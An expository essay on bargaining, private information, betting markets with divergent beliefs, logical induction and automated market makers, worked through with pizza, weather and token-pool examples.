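John and David also need compatible expectations about the offers. Suppose John thinks the second offer will be anchovy with probability 0.6 and pepperoni with probability 0.2, and David thinks the reverse. Each expects to give way often and benefit rarely, so each will sign only if the other's promise is at least 1.5 times as likely to bind as his own. No contract with any chance of binding either of them can meet both conditions.

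Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this problem. If John and David have coins, the earlier side payment of 1.5 coins to whoever gives way is enough. Each is then half a coin better off whenever either promise takes effect, so their forecasts no longer matter.

When some swaps can't be reversed, traders may have no reason to sign a contract. If nobody will give anything for an anchovy pizza, John's promise leaves him worse off whenever anchovy follows mushroom, and David's promise is worthless, so John won't sign. The pair aren't missing a certain gain, though, because they can't trade from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni.

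Wentworth accepts that his argument is weaker here. The pair could agree to rank pepperoni above anchovy, but they would never act on that ranking, so they have no reason to care whether they agree. We could describe their behaviour with a utility function that gives mushroom and anchovy the same utility, because they never face the one swap that would contradict it, but their interests would be no closer together.

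### Two money pumps at once

Thornley also questions whether avoiding dominated results requires a utility function even when a designer sets the preferences. A result is dominated here if the agent could have ended with something she prefers. His example uses two sequences of offers, each with probability 1/2, and an agent who can't tell at the first step which one she is in:

- In the first, she chooses the egg or the album. If she chose the album, someone offers her the egg plus a dollar in exchange.
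- In the second, she makes the same first choice. If she chose the egg, someone offers her the album plus a dollar in exchange.

Choosing the egg in the first sequence is a mistake, because she could have had the egg and a dollar. Choosing the album in the second is a mistake for the same reason. If she chooses the egg with probability p, the probability of a dominated result is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

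A designer who commits her to the egg or the album changes only p, so the probability stays at one half.

A commitment helps if one sequence is more likely than the other. If the first has probability 0.6, committing her to the album lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4, but it also removes any chance that she ends with the album and a dollar. To get the chance of a dominated result below 0.4, the designer would have to let her look ahead.

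Even with equal odds, a commitment that covers both steps can still move probability from worse options to better ones, as Wentworth and Lorell claim. Suppose she tosses a coin between egg and album and then keeps whatever she has, so she ends with each half the time. If the designer commits her to choose the album first and then accept the egg plus a dollar, she ends with the egg and a dollar half the time and the album half the time. This is better by her own preferences, although half her results are still dominated, because in the second sequence she could have had a dollar with the album. Thornley is right that commitment needn't eliminate dominated results, but his example doesn't rule out this kind of improvement.

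### When tastes are private

All the contracts so far assume that John knows how much David likes anchovy. If he doesn't, John has a reason to exaggerate how much he would lose by consenting, and David has a reason to play down how much he would gain. Selling John's consent is then like selling any object.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. Both traders care only about their average gain. The theorem is that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions when both act in their own interest:

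1. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never when he values it less.
2. Neither trader, knowing his own value, expects to lose by taking part.
3. No outsider adds money.

Suppose John's cost of consenting and David's benefit are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 coin. If David's benefit is v, an efficient procedure must give him the anchovy whenever John's cost is below v, which has probability v. If David's benefit were slightly higher, he could claim it was v and gain the difference with probability v. To keep him honest, the procedure must let his expected gain rise with his benefit at rate v, so that gain must be at least v²/2. This averages 1/6 of a coin over all possible benefits, and by the same reasoning John must also get at least 1/6. But efficient swaps produce an average total gain of only 1/6, so somebody would have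 to put in another 1/6.

Without that subsidy, the best possible procedure has them swap only when David's benefit exceeds John's cost by at least a quarter of a coin. They can achieve this with a simple game in which both name a price and, if David's is higher, they swap at the average of the two. Each shades his price in his own favour, so they miss about 44% of the worthwhile swaps. They lose only about 16% of the total gain, because the missed swaps are the least valuable.

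If John and David sign a contract before either learns how he feels about anchovy, each can put 1/12 of a coin towards the shortfall and expect 1/6 of a coin back. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with showing that such efficient procedures exist without a subsidy. But if David already knows he barely cares about anchovy, he expects almost nothing back and won't pay. Traders usually know their own tastes before they meet, so the theorem applies to most of the contracts they might write.

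The theorem has limits:

- It fails when values can't vary continuously. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal probability, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.
- *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is usually possible if the traders' utility functions aren't simply a value for the object plus money, provided that private information doesn't affect them too much.
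- A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, reports that the result can also fail when traders can exchange any quantity of a good.

The loss can also be modest. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that private information prevents at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the example with John and David, a fixed price of half a coin would capture three-quarters of the gains.

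*Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that taking the price from an outside market avoids the problem for a single object, if we ask only for the trades that both sides want at that price. The impossibility returns when they trade several units or several kinds of goods.

The inefficiency shrinks towards nothing as the number of buyers and sellers of ordinary goods grows, but for public goods, which everybody shares, it gets worse as the group grows. A contract that every trader must sign is closer to a public good, since any trader can hold out for a larger share by claiming to value the contract less than he does.

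### Promises that somebody must keep

The traders also have to keep their promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, and David will be tempted to break his once he has the anchovy. In Soares's million-dollar example, the trader who learns he will lose a dollar has the same temptation. Two castaways who see a boat with room for one would both rather toss a coin than drown, but the loser has nothing to gain by honouring the result.

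Soares thinks sufficiently capable agents wouldn't need a court. They would follow the policy they would have wanted to agree on, even after learning that it had left them worse off. This behavior depends on a contested theory of rational choice, and on each agent being able to tell that the other reasons in the same way. He also concedes that the traders' utility functions don't determine how they should divide the gains, so they need some shared idea of what is fair. In the pizza example, David could give way with any probability from 1/4 to 1, and two stubborn people could argue for a long time over which to choose.

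People also leave things out of contracts on purpose. *More is Less* points out that contracts often omit events that the parties could easily foresee and describe, so the cost of writing them in can't be the whole explanation. It suggests that a clause about an event leaves the parties less to argue about if the event happens, but can make renegotiation harder if it doesn't, because they then have the clause as a point of comparison. When the parties agree on what a reasonable division would be, they may do better leaving the event out of the contract. But John and David's contract has to settle in advance what happens at every gap.

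Some of this may be easier for traders that are programs. *NDAI* (2025) models an inventor and a buyer whose AI agents bargain inside a sealed computing environment. The buyer's agent can examine the invention before paying. If the two agree, a program automatically releases the invention and the payment, so neither side has to trust the other to deliver. The same approach could enforce David's promise about the pepperoni, but it wouldn't stop him from misstating how much he likes anchovy unless he were a program whose utility function the other side could inspect.

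### If there is no representative agent, why isn't somebody rich?

Wentworth and Lorell end with a challenge to economists. If a market has no representative agent, meaning that it doesn't behave like a single utility maximiser, its traders could all gain from a contract, and whoever arranged it could make money by taking a cut. They think most of the work would be in designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people and then selling them.

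The challenge conflates two kinds of representative agent. A market whose purchases depend on who has the money lacks a demand representative, even if its traders have already made every mutually beneficial deal. In that case, nobody can earn a fee by pointing out that the representative is missing. If such a market is complete and its traders share the same beliefs, it still has a fitted representative, with Negishi weights that depend on the traders' wealth. The post's alternative title, *Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences*, is right in this sense.

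The challenge does apply to incomplete markets, where traders would like to insure each other or bind themselves but can't. The unrealised gains there are real, but an arranger may be unable to collect much of them. Myerson and Satterthwaite show how to find the most profitable scheme for a broker who doesn't know the traders' values. Under their scheme for John's consent, the broker arranges the swap only when David's benefit exceeds John's cost by at least half a coin. This happens one time in eight, although the swap is worthwhile half the time. The broker earns 1/24 of a coin on average, John and David share another 1/24, and the other half of the possible gain is lost. If finding the pair, writing the contract and enforcing it costs the broker more than 1/24 of a coin, he won't offer the service, and John and David will keep vetoing each other's pizzas.

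## Traders with different beliefs and shifting wealth

Traders who disagree about what will happen have a reason to bet with each other. When the bets pay out, wealth moves to the traders who thought the actual outcome more likely, and they have more influence on the next price. A market's prices can therefore respond to events even if none of its traders changes their beliefs.

### Prices as wealth-weighted beliefs

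Helen thinks the probability of rain on any given market day is 0.8, and Igor thinks it is 0.4. Each has 100 coins and a utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth. They trade two kinds of ticket, one that pays 1 coin if it rains and one that pays 1 coin if it stays dry.

*Condorcet Markets* (2023) gives the best stake for such a trader, known as a Kelly bettor. If she believes rain has probability b and a rain ticket costs p, she should spend a fraction (b − p)/(1 − p) of her wealth on rain tickets when b is above p, and (p − b)/p on dry tickets when b is below p. At a price of 0.6, Helen spends 50 coins on rain tickets, and Igor spends 33.3 coins on dry tickets at 0.4 each. Each buys 83.3 tickets, and the 83.3 coins they spend in total exactly cover the payout whether or not it rains.

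| | Before | After a wet day | After a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's wealth | 100 | 133.3 | 50 |
| Igor's wealth | 100 | 66.7 | 150 |
| Price of a rain ticket for the next market day | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

To explain these prices, we can imagine that each trader spends all their money on tickets, since one rain ticket and one dry ticket together are as good as a coin. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their money in proportion to their probabilities, just as Alice divided hers between peppers and mushrooms in proportion to her weights. Someone with wealth w spends bw on rain tickets and has wb/p coins if it rains.

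Helen and Igor bet only with each other, so rain can't change their total wealth. If sᵢ is trader i's share of that total, then Σsᵢbᵢ/p = 1, or

p = Σ sᵢbᵢ.

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. After rain, trader i's share becomes

sᵢbᵢ / Σ sⱼbⱼ.

This is Bayes' rule, with sᵢ as the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and bᵢ as the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) derives the same rule from the bettors' stakes. Helen's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one wet day, and the next price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.667. The price matches the forecast of a single person who began by thinking Helen and Igor equally likely to be right and learned from each day's weather, even though neither Helen nor Igor has changed their beliefs.

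The price equals the average belief only because both traders have logarithmic utility and their total wealth is the same whether or not it rains. Otherwise the price would also reflect how much they value extra money when it rains, as risk-neutral probabilities generally do.

### Why the weights have to move

Suppose a bookmaker always gives Helen's and Igor's probabilities equal weight. He charges 0.6 for a ticket on rain on the first day and, whatever happens that day, 0.6 for a ticket on rain on the second. For a ticket that pays if it rains on both days, Helen's probability is 0.64 and Igor's is 0.16, so the bookmaker quotes 0.40.

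A customer sells him a ticket that pays one coin if both days are wet. She receives 0.40 for it and spends 0.36 on 0.6 of a ticket for the first day. If the first day is dry, she owes nothing and keeps the remaining 0.04. If it is wet, she collects 0.6 coins and buys a full ticket for the second day, which covers whatever she owes, so she again keeps 0.04. Wealth weights remove this profit because they raise the price of the second ticket to 0.667 after a wet first day, and 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.40, the price of the two-day ticket.

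The same problem affects people who share a decision without trading tickets. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing the cake's colour. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about the colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

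A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this policy. By the time it cuts the cake, it knows the colour, and the colour affects nobody's utility. It therefore splits the cake if Alice's weight is between a third and two-thirds, and otherwise gives it all to the same person every time. (Exact ties don't help, because one of the two would still expect at most 20.)

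An efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of what Alice expects by her own beliefs and what Bob expects by his. Alice's expectation counts what happens to a red cake nine times as heavily as what happens to a green one, and Bob's does the reverse. When the robot sees red, it should therefore multiply Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. If they started with equal weights, giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. Had they been only 60% sure of their colours, the whole cake would score 18, and the robot would split it. In general, if wᵢ is person i's starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person gave to the observations o, the weight becomes

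wᵢPᵢ(o).

Helen's and Igor's wealth shares change in the same proportions. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights are multiplied by the same number, so their ratios stay fixed. Critch and Russell thus recover John Harsanyi's older theorem that a group with shared beliefs maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities.

### One group probability and one group utility

If the group must adopt every preference that all its members share, then in general the only way to combine their different probabilities and different utilities into one expected-utility maximiser is to make one member a dictator. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed this in 1979 and Mongin in 1995, as Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) report in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*.

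In the cake example, unanimity requires the group to value each policy by a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. If Alice has any weight, the group must care nine times as much about her share of a red cake as about her share of a green one. Since she doesn't care about colour itself, the group's probability of red must be 0.9. By the same reasoning, it must be 0.1 if Bob has any weight, so no single probability works when both do. This contradiction arises when members differ in both utilities and probabilities. If they differ only in utilities, the group can add those up with fixed weights, and if they differ only in probabilities, it can average them.

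Critch and Russell's policy does maximise expected utility for a stranger kind of imaginary agent. This agent believes that a coin toss decided whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is correct, and it cares about each person's utility only if that person's picture is correct. After seeing a red cake, it is 90% sure that Alice's picture is correct, so it gives her the cake. Neither Alice nor Bob has preferences like these. The policy also depends on Bob being willing to honour it after the cake turns out red.

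Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed another solution in 2004. They require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities, which allows it to average both probabilities and utilities. But with equal weights, such a group gives red a probability of 0.5 and values the bet on the cake at 15 and the even split at 20, so it rejects the bet even though both members want it.

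### When wealth moves to accurate traders

Each wet day doubles the ratio of Helen's wealth to Igor's, because 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each dry day cuts it to a third, because 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. In the long run, Helen ends up with nearly all the wealth if it rains on more than about 61.3% of market days, and Igor does if it rains on fewer.

Suppose the true probability is 0.6. Then the first price was exactly right, but Igor still ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price drifts towards 0.4. Betting moves wealth to the trader who predicts best, which can spoil an average that was more accurate than either trader's belief. A third bettor who believed 0.6 would eventually win both traders' money and keep the price right.

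Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, studied traders who also choose how much to consume and how much to save. When markets are complete and traders are equally patient, wealth moves to those with accurate beliefs. Their utility functions needn't be logarithmic. The reason can be read off the condition for an efficient allocation, which Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) give in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. For equally patient traders i and j, who consume cᵢ and cⱼ after some history of events, it is

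uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = k · Pⱼ(history) / Pᵢ(history),

where k is a constant and each P is the probability that the trader gave to that history. If i is accurate and j keeps making the same mistake, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. Trader i's marginal utility can't do the same, because there is only so much for her to consume. So j's marginal utility must grow without limit, which means that his consumption falls towards nothing.

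A trader with inaccurate beliefs can outlast an accurate one by being more patient. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to an even chance loses wealth relative to an equally patient, accurate trader at about 2% a period. If the accurate trader's discount rate is higher than his by more than about 2 percentage points a period, her share of wealth shrinks toward zero instead.

Blume and Easley also showed that accurate traders can lose out when markets are incomplete. Consider two farmers who can't bet on the weather. The grain they sow returns fourfold in a wet year, and in a dry year they get back only what they sowed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. One farmer knows this, and the other thinks that a wet year has probability 0.6. Each gets utility equal to the square root of what they eat, values each year's utility at 0.6 of the previous year's, and plans for an endless future.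 The best fraction of the harvest to sow is then

(0.6 × (1 + q))²,

where q is the farmer's probability of a wet year. The accurate farmer sows 81% and the optimist 92%. Their fields do equally well every year, so the optimist's stock grows about 14% a year faster whatever the weather. If they start equal, he has 3.6 times as much grain as she does after ten years. If they could bet on the weather, his consumption would instead fall behind hers by about 4% a year on average. Without such bets, his mistake only makes him save more.

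### A market of programs that bet on mathematics

People can also disagree about facts that enough thinking would settle, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities for such claims as market prices. A ticket on a mathematical sentence is worth 1 coin if the sentence is true. Each day, a slow process adds newly proven sentences to a list, and Dₙ is the list on day n. The traders are programs, and a trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

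Most tickets can't be settled on most days, so we need a way to value what a trader holds. Consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that simple propositional logic can't yet rule out, given Dₙ. For each such assignment V, let V(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of all the trader's orders up to day n, including the cash it has paid and received. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values,

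{ V(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, V consistent with Dₙ },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Its possible loss is limited, and its possible gain isn't.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents per day up to then. From day t on, every ticket is certainly worth one coin, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also exploit the market with tickets that never pay. Suppose logicians prove that at least one of two sentences is true, though neither can be proven alone. If tickets on the two sentences are priced at 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for 5 coins, and together they are worth at least 10 coins.

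The limited-loss requirement excludes a gambler who keeps raising his stakes until he wins. But this standard is more lenient than inexploitability as defined earlier, because a market can meet it while losing a finite amount to any number of traders.

For a single trader, suitable prices are those that the following rule leaves unchanged. If the trader orders x tickets on a sentence at price v, with negative x meaning a sale, the price moves to v + x, or to the nearest limit if that falls outside 0 to 1. A trader's orders must change continuously with prices, so such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that cost a full coin and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't profit. For example, a trader that orders 0.7 − v tickets orders none at a price of 0.7. Without continuity, there might be no such price. A trader could buy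 a ticket on the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, and it would profit at any price.

A computer can only approximate the fixed point, but it can get close enough to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ coins. The trader therefore gains at most 1 coin in total.

Garrabrant and colleagues then merge all efficiently computable traders into one. They list the programs and scale down each one's orders so that it can never lose more than b coins. They do this for every whole number b, and give program number k with limit b a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the combined order. The merged trader can lose at most

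Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = 2 coins.

If any program on the list could gain without limit, the merged trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that gain and lose at most 2 coins on the rest. But the prices limit the merged trader's gain to 1 coin. So no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Prices that meet this criterion have many properties of good reasoning. The price of each sentence settles, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy tickets on it low and sell them high. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability and every provable sentence costs a full coin. Prices also come to reflect patterns long before anyone proves the individual cases. If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, a ticket on the nth digit being a 7 eventually costs about 10 cents.

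These guarantees apply only in the long run. No program can calculate how long it will take for the price of a given provable sentence to get close to 1, because such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable. The market would also still meet the criterion if its prices on the first million days were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

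### Is there always a market behind the prices?

In this construction, an algorithm sets the prices and nobody takes the other side of the merged trader's orders. Wentworth argues that we can always supply the missing side. He claims that markets are universal for logical induction, meaning that any prices that meet the criterion, however they were computed, are also the prices of some market of traders.

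His proof adds one trader, who takes the opposite side of all the others' combined trades, so supply equals demand at any starting prices. If the prices are bad, this works only until the extra trader runs out of money. If the prices meet the criterion, the others' gains are limited and so are the extra trader's losses, so he can trade forever with a large enough budget.

This works for any finite number of traders. With infinitely many, the total gain can be unlimited even if each trader's gain is limited, so their stakes have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Suitable stakes exist, but the argument gives no way to compute them.

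Wentworth takes the result as a reason to model many systems as markets of subagents, rather than with utility functions as people do now. But the market, like his committees of pizza eaters, reproduces only the system's behaviour. The extra trader is defined by the prices he is supposed to explain, so his existence is not evidence that anything inside the system trades.

### Gains that depend on disagreement

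Helen and Igor both expected to gain from their bet, so by the usual definition it was a Pareto improvement. Gilboa and colleagues question whether such trades should count as Pareto improvements. They compare two pairs of people. In the first pair, each person has an apple and a banana. One values an apple at two bananas, and the other has the reverse tastes. They swap so that each has two of the fruit they prefer. In the second pair, each person has a dollar. One thinks the price of oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year with probability 2/3, and the other thinks the probability is 1/3. They bet their dollars, and each gets both if the outcome they think more likely happens. The mathematics is identical, but the bet depends on beliefs about oil that can't both be right, rather than on a difference in tastes.

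Under the no-betting criterion, a change is an improvement only if

1. everyone affected prefers it, given their own beliefs, and
2. there is some single belief under which, if they all held it, they would all still prefer it.

The fruit swap passes the test, but the oil bet fails. Traders may hold different beliefs, as long as the trade doesn't depend on the difference. For example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. An investor who cares only about average returns thinks the chance is 30%, and he puts up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. If there would be no company without him, the deal would attract both of them at any shared probability of success above 1/6.

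Helen and Igor's bet fails the test. Judged by the true probability of rain, Helen gains only if that probability is above about 0.71, and Igor only if it is below 0.5. Between those values, both would have been better off keeping their 100 coins. The bet on the cake also fails, because no shared belief can give both red and green a probability above 2/3. An efficient policy in Critch and Russell's sense can therefore include bets that this test doesn't count as gains.

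Blume and colleagues prove more generally that if two traders disagree about the probability of some history of events, an allocation that is efficient by their own beliefs and leaves both of them something can't be efficient under any one true distribution. The ratio of the traders' marginal utilities varies across histories when their beliefs differ, but it would have to be constant if both used the true probabilities. They conclude that some limits on trade may help. But a regulator doesn't know the true probabilities either, and if the probability of rain is 0.8, stopping the bet hurts Helen.

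They also note that the no-betting criterion can be intransitive, though it never produces a cycle of improvements. One allocation may improve on a second, and the second on a third, without the first improving on the third.

The criterion also depends on a particular view of probability. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in a later draft of *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, grant that it is pointless if everyone can measure probabilities and agree on them. It is also pointless if probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of choices, because beliefs then deserve no different treatment from tastes. They take the intermediate view that beliefs can be mistaken even though nobody can objectively measure the right ones.

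An outsider doesn't have to settle that question to make a sure profit. If Helen and Igor accept the criterion and refuse to bet with each other, but still trade with strangers at prices they like, he can profit from their disagreement as he did with the three bettors on the horse race. To prevent this, they must either bet with each other until they value tickets equally or refuse his offers too.

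## Market makers that follow a fixed formula

Helen could bet on rain only because Igor was there to take the other side. A market maker is a trader or program that always quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, so buyers and sellers don't need to find each other. Many market makers are now programs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that can also run code. People called liquidity providers deposit two kinds of token in a pool, and the program trades those tokens with anyone at prices it computes from a fixed formula. The best-known formula, from early versions of the exchange Uniswap, keeps the product of the two quantities in the pool constant.

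Suppose a pool holds 100 pepper tokens and 100 mushroom tokens, each worth one pepper or one mushroom, so the product of the two amounts is 10,000. If a trader adds 25 peppers, the pool has 125. To keep the product at 10,000, it must hold 80 mushrooms, so he receives 20. If he returns those 20, he gets his 25 peppers back and the pool again has 100 of each. Splitting the trade doesn't change the total he receives. If he adds 10 peppers and then 15, he gets 9.1 mushrooms and then 10.9.

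The price for a very small trade is the ratio of the two stocks. During this trade it falls from 1 mushroom per pepper to 80/125 = 0.64, and the trader gets an average of 0.8 mushrooms per pepper.

### A utility function over reserves

Alice and Bob also scored their baskets by multiplying the two quantities, but they accepted trades to raise the score. The pool accepts trades that leave it unchanged. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, study all programs that work this way, which they call constant-function market makers. Let q list the program's reserves and r list what a trader pays in, with negative numbers for what he takes out. The program accepts r exactly when

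φ(q + r) = φ(q),

where φ is some fixed function, such as the product.

They then leave out fees and new deposits, and ask which programs must have such a function. They require four things:

- The program never offers a trade if it also offers another that costs the trader less of something and no more of anything else.
- Any two trades that a trader can make in succession are also available as a single trade.
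- A trader can exchange any bundle of tokens for some quantity of any other bundle.
- A trader who repeats an exchange never gets a better rate the second time.

A program that starts from given reserves meets all four requirements if and only if it keeps constant some function of its reserves that is concave and increases with the amount of every token. The first three requirements are enough to guarantee that the program keeps some function constant. The second means that the program can reach in one trade any reserves it can reach in many. Together with the first and third, this means that the set of reachable reserves never changes. Any function that has one value on that set and a different value elsewhere therefore describes every trade the program accepts. The fourth requirement makes it possible to choose a concave function.

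The same requirements make the program inexploitable. The first and third imply that doing nothing is always an option, so no single trade can take tokens from the pool for free. The second makes any series of trades equivalent to a single trade, so no series can either.

The curve gives less information than a person's utility function. A pool without fees never leaves the curve it starts on, so its trades show only which combinations of reserves count as equally good. We have to compare pools with different starting reserves to rank one curve above another. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one function covers all starting points if the program's offers depend only on its current reserves.

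If the program must also never owe tokens, φ has to fall to its lowest value as any one token runs out. The product does this, because it is zero when either quantity is zero. But a pool that kept the sum of the two quantities constant would sell peppers for one mushroom each until it had none left, and then it couldn't fill the next order.

### Tickets on the weather

These programs first appeared in prediction markets, where they sell tickets on events. They set prices with a cost function C. If q lists the tickets sold so far, someone who buys the tickets in r pays C(q + r) − C(q) coins. Frongillo and colleagues show how to convert every well-behaved cost function into a constant-function market maker and back. The conversion works because a set of one ticket on each outcome is always worth one coin, so the program can use these sets instead of coins.

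Suppose a pool holds 100 wet tickets and 100 dry ones, and keeps their product constant. A bettor exchanges 25 coins for 25 tickets of each kind, then pays her dry tickets into the pool and receives 20 wet ones. She now has 45 wet tickets, and the pool's price for one has risen from 0.5 to 125/205, or about 0.61. The equivalent cost function is

C(q) = ½(q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)),

where k is the square root of the product, here 100. Buying 45 wet tickets raises C from 100 to 125, so a program using this function would also charge her 25 coins.

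A bettor who cares only about her average winnings keeps buying until the price matches her own probability, so the formula rewards honest forecasts. When the price of rain is p, the pool has k√((1 − p)/p) wet tickets left. By moving the price from 0.5 to 0.61, the bettor gains 100 − 80 = 20 coins if it rains, and she loses 25 if it doesn't. (Frongillo and colleagues print the fraction in this scoring rule upside down. That version would reward people for calling the true outcome unlikely.)

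Chen and Pennock had derived the same cost function in 2007 from a market maker that has a belief and a utility function and accepts any bet that leaves its expected utility unchanged. If it gives rain a probability of one half and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it keeps the number of rain tickets it holds times the number of no-rain tickets constant. A constant-product pool therefore trades like a person with logarithmic utility who gains no expected utility from any trade.

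None of this explains why designers should prefer the product to other functions. Schlegel, Kwaśnicki and Mamageishvili (2022), in *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers*, take the existence of a function for granted and ask what singles out the popular ones. For pools with at least three tokens, they require independence, so that the exchange rate between two tokens doesn't depend on the stock of a third. What follows depends on the second requirement:

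- If multiplying all reserves by the same number must leave the exchange rates unchanged, the result is a family that includes the constant product. Scale-free preferences have the same property.
- If a full set of tickets must always cost the same, the result is the standard prediction-market formula, C(q) = b ln Σ e^(qᵢ/b), or a constant sum.

Within the first family, the constant-product formula gives traders the best terms of any formula that treats all tokens alike and never lets the pool run out of one. For example, if two pools each held 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, one that kept 1/peppers + 1/mushrooms constant would give 16.7 mushrooms for 25 peppers, while a constant-product pool would give 20.

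### Two pools that act as one

Suppose two constant-product pools without fees trade the same tokens, and their products are k₁ and k₂. If arbitrageurs keep both at a price of P mushrooms per pepper, pool i holds √(kᵢ/P) peppers and √(kᵢP) mushrooms. Together the pools hold

(√k₁ + √k₂)/√P peppers and (√k₁ + √k₂)√P mushrooms.

When we multiply these totals, P cancels and leaves (√k₁ + √k₂)². The pair therefore acts as one pool whose √k is the sum of theirs. For example, a pool with 100 of each token and a pool with 50 of each act like one with 150 of each. A trader who puts 25 peppers into the first and 12.5 into the second receives 20 + 10 = 30 mushrooms, the same as he would get from the single large pool for 37.5 peppers.

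By itself, this shows little about markets. The two pools have identical scale-free tastes, and people with identical scale-free tastes have a common utility function no matter how wealth moves between them. Pools with different formulas are a better test. When the price of a pepper rose from 1 coin to 4 and returned to 1, the traders who kept 90% and 50% of their wealth in peppers ended with 67.4% of their joint wealth in peppers, down from 70%. Let us replace them with two pools:

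| Price of a pepper | Pool that keeps peppers^0.9 × coins^0.1 constant | Pool that keeps peppers × coins constant | Share of total value in peppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 peppers, 10 coins | 50 peppers, 50 coins | 70% |
| 4 | 78.3 peppers, 34.8 coins | 25 peppers, 100 coins | 75.4% |
| 1 again | 90 peppers, 10 coins | 50 peppers, 50 coins | 70% |

The share returns to 70% because outsiders take all the surplus from every trade. The value of each pool's function never changes, so the pools' total reserves depend only on the current price. These totals stay on one Scitovsky curve, which shows the smallest totals that would keep both functions at their current values. A single utility maximiser with that indifference curve would hold the same totals at every price, so the pools have a representative agent.

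If the pools' formulas differ, that agent depends on the pools' sizes. When a liquidity provider moves tokens from one pool to the other, the pair moves to another Scitovsky curve, which may cross the original one.

### What the pool gives up

The trader who kept half her wealth in peppers started with 50 peppers and 50 coins, worth 100 coins in total. After the price rose and returned to its starting level, her holdings were worth 156.25 coins. The constant-product pool started with the same goods and ended with them unchanged. Both sell peppers when the price rises and buy them back when it falls, but she sells at 4 coins each, while the pool sells 25 peppers for 50 coins, an average of 2 each, and later buys them back for the same 50.

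In *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) measure the difference by imagining an investor who makes the pool's trades at the outside market's prices. She would sell 25 peppers at 4 coins each, buy 25 at 1 coin each, and end with goods worth 175 coins. The pool's loss-versus-rebalancing is her final wealth minus its own, or 75 coins. Arbitrageurs earned the same amount by buying 25 peppers from the pool for 50 coins and selling them on the outside market for 100, then buying 25 there for 25 coins and selling them to the pool for 50.

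The loss depends on how the price moves as well as where it goes. If the price had paused at 2 in each direction, arbitrageurs would have adjusted the pool there too, and would have earned about 35 coins instead of 75. For a small price change dP, the pool sells dx peppers at a price about halfway between the old one and the new one. It therefore loses about dx·dP/2 compared with selling at the new price. If σ is the volatility, meaning the typical size of percentage price changes over a unit of time, the average loss per unit of time is

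½σ²P² |dx/dP|.

For a constant-product pool, x = √(k/P) and the reserves are worth 2√(kP), so the pool loses σ²/8 of its value. With a volatility of 5% a day, that is 0.03125% a day, or about 11% over a year. The pool with 90% of its value in peppers trades less when the price moves, so it loses only 0.045σ² of its value.

This loss can continue as long as prices move, but it is not a money pump. After the round trip, the pool has as many peppers and coins as before. No one can reduce its reserves by trading only with the pool, because any trade that did so would lower the product. An arbitrageur profits only if someone elsewhere will pay more for a pepper than the pool charges, and that outside price is not part of the formula. Milionis and colleagues compare the arbitrageur to a high-speed trader who buys at someone else's outdated quote before they can cancel it.

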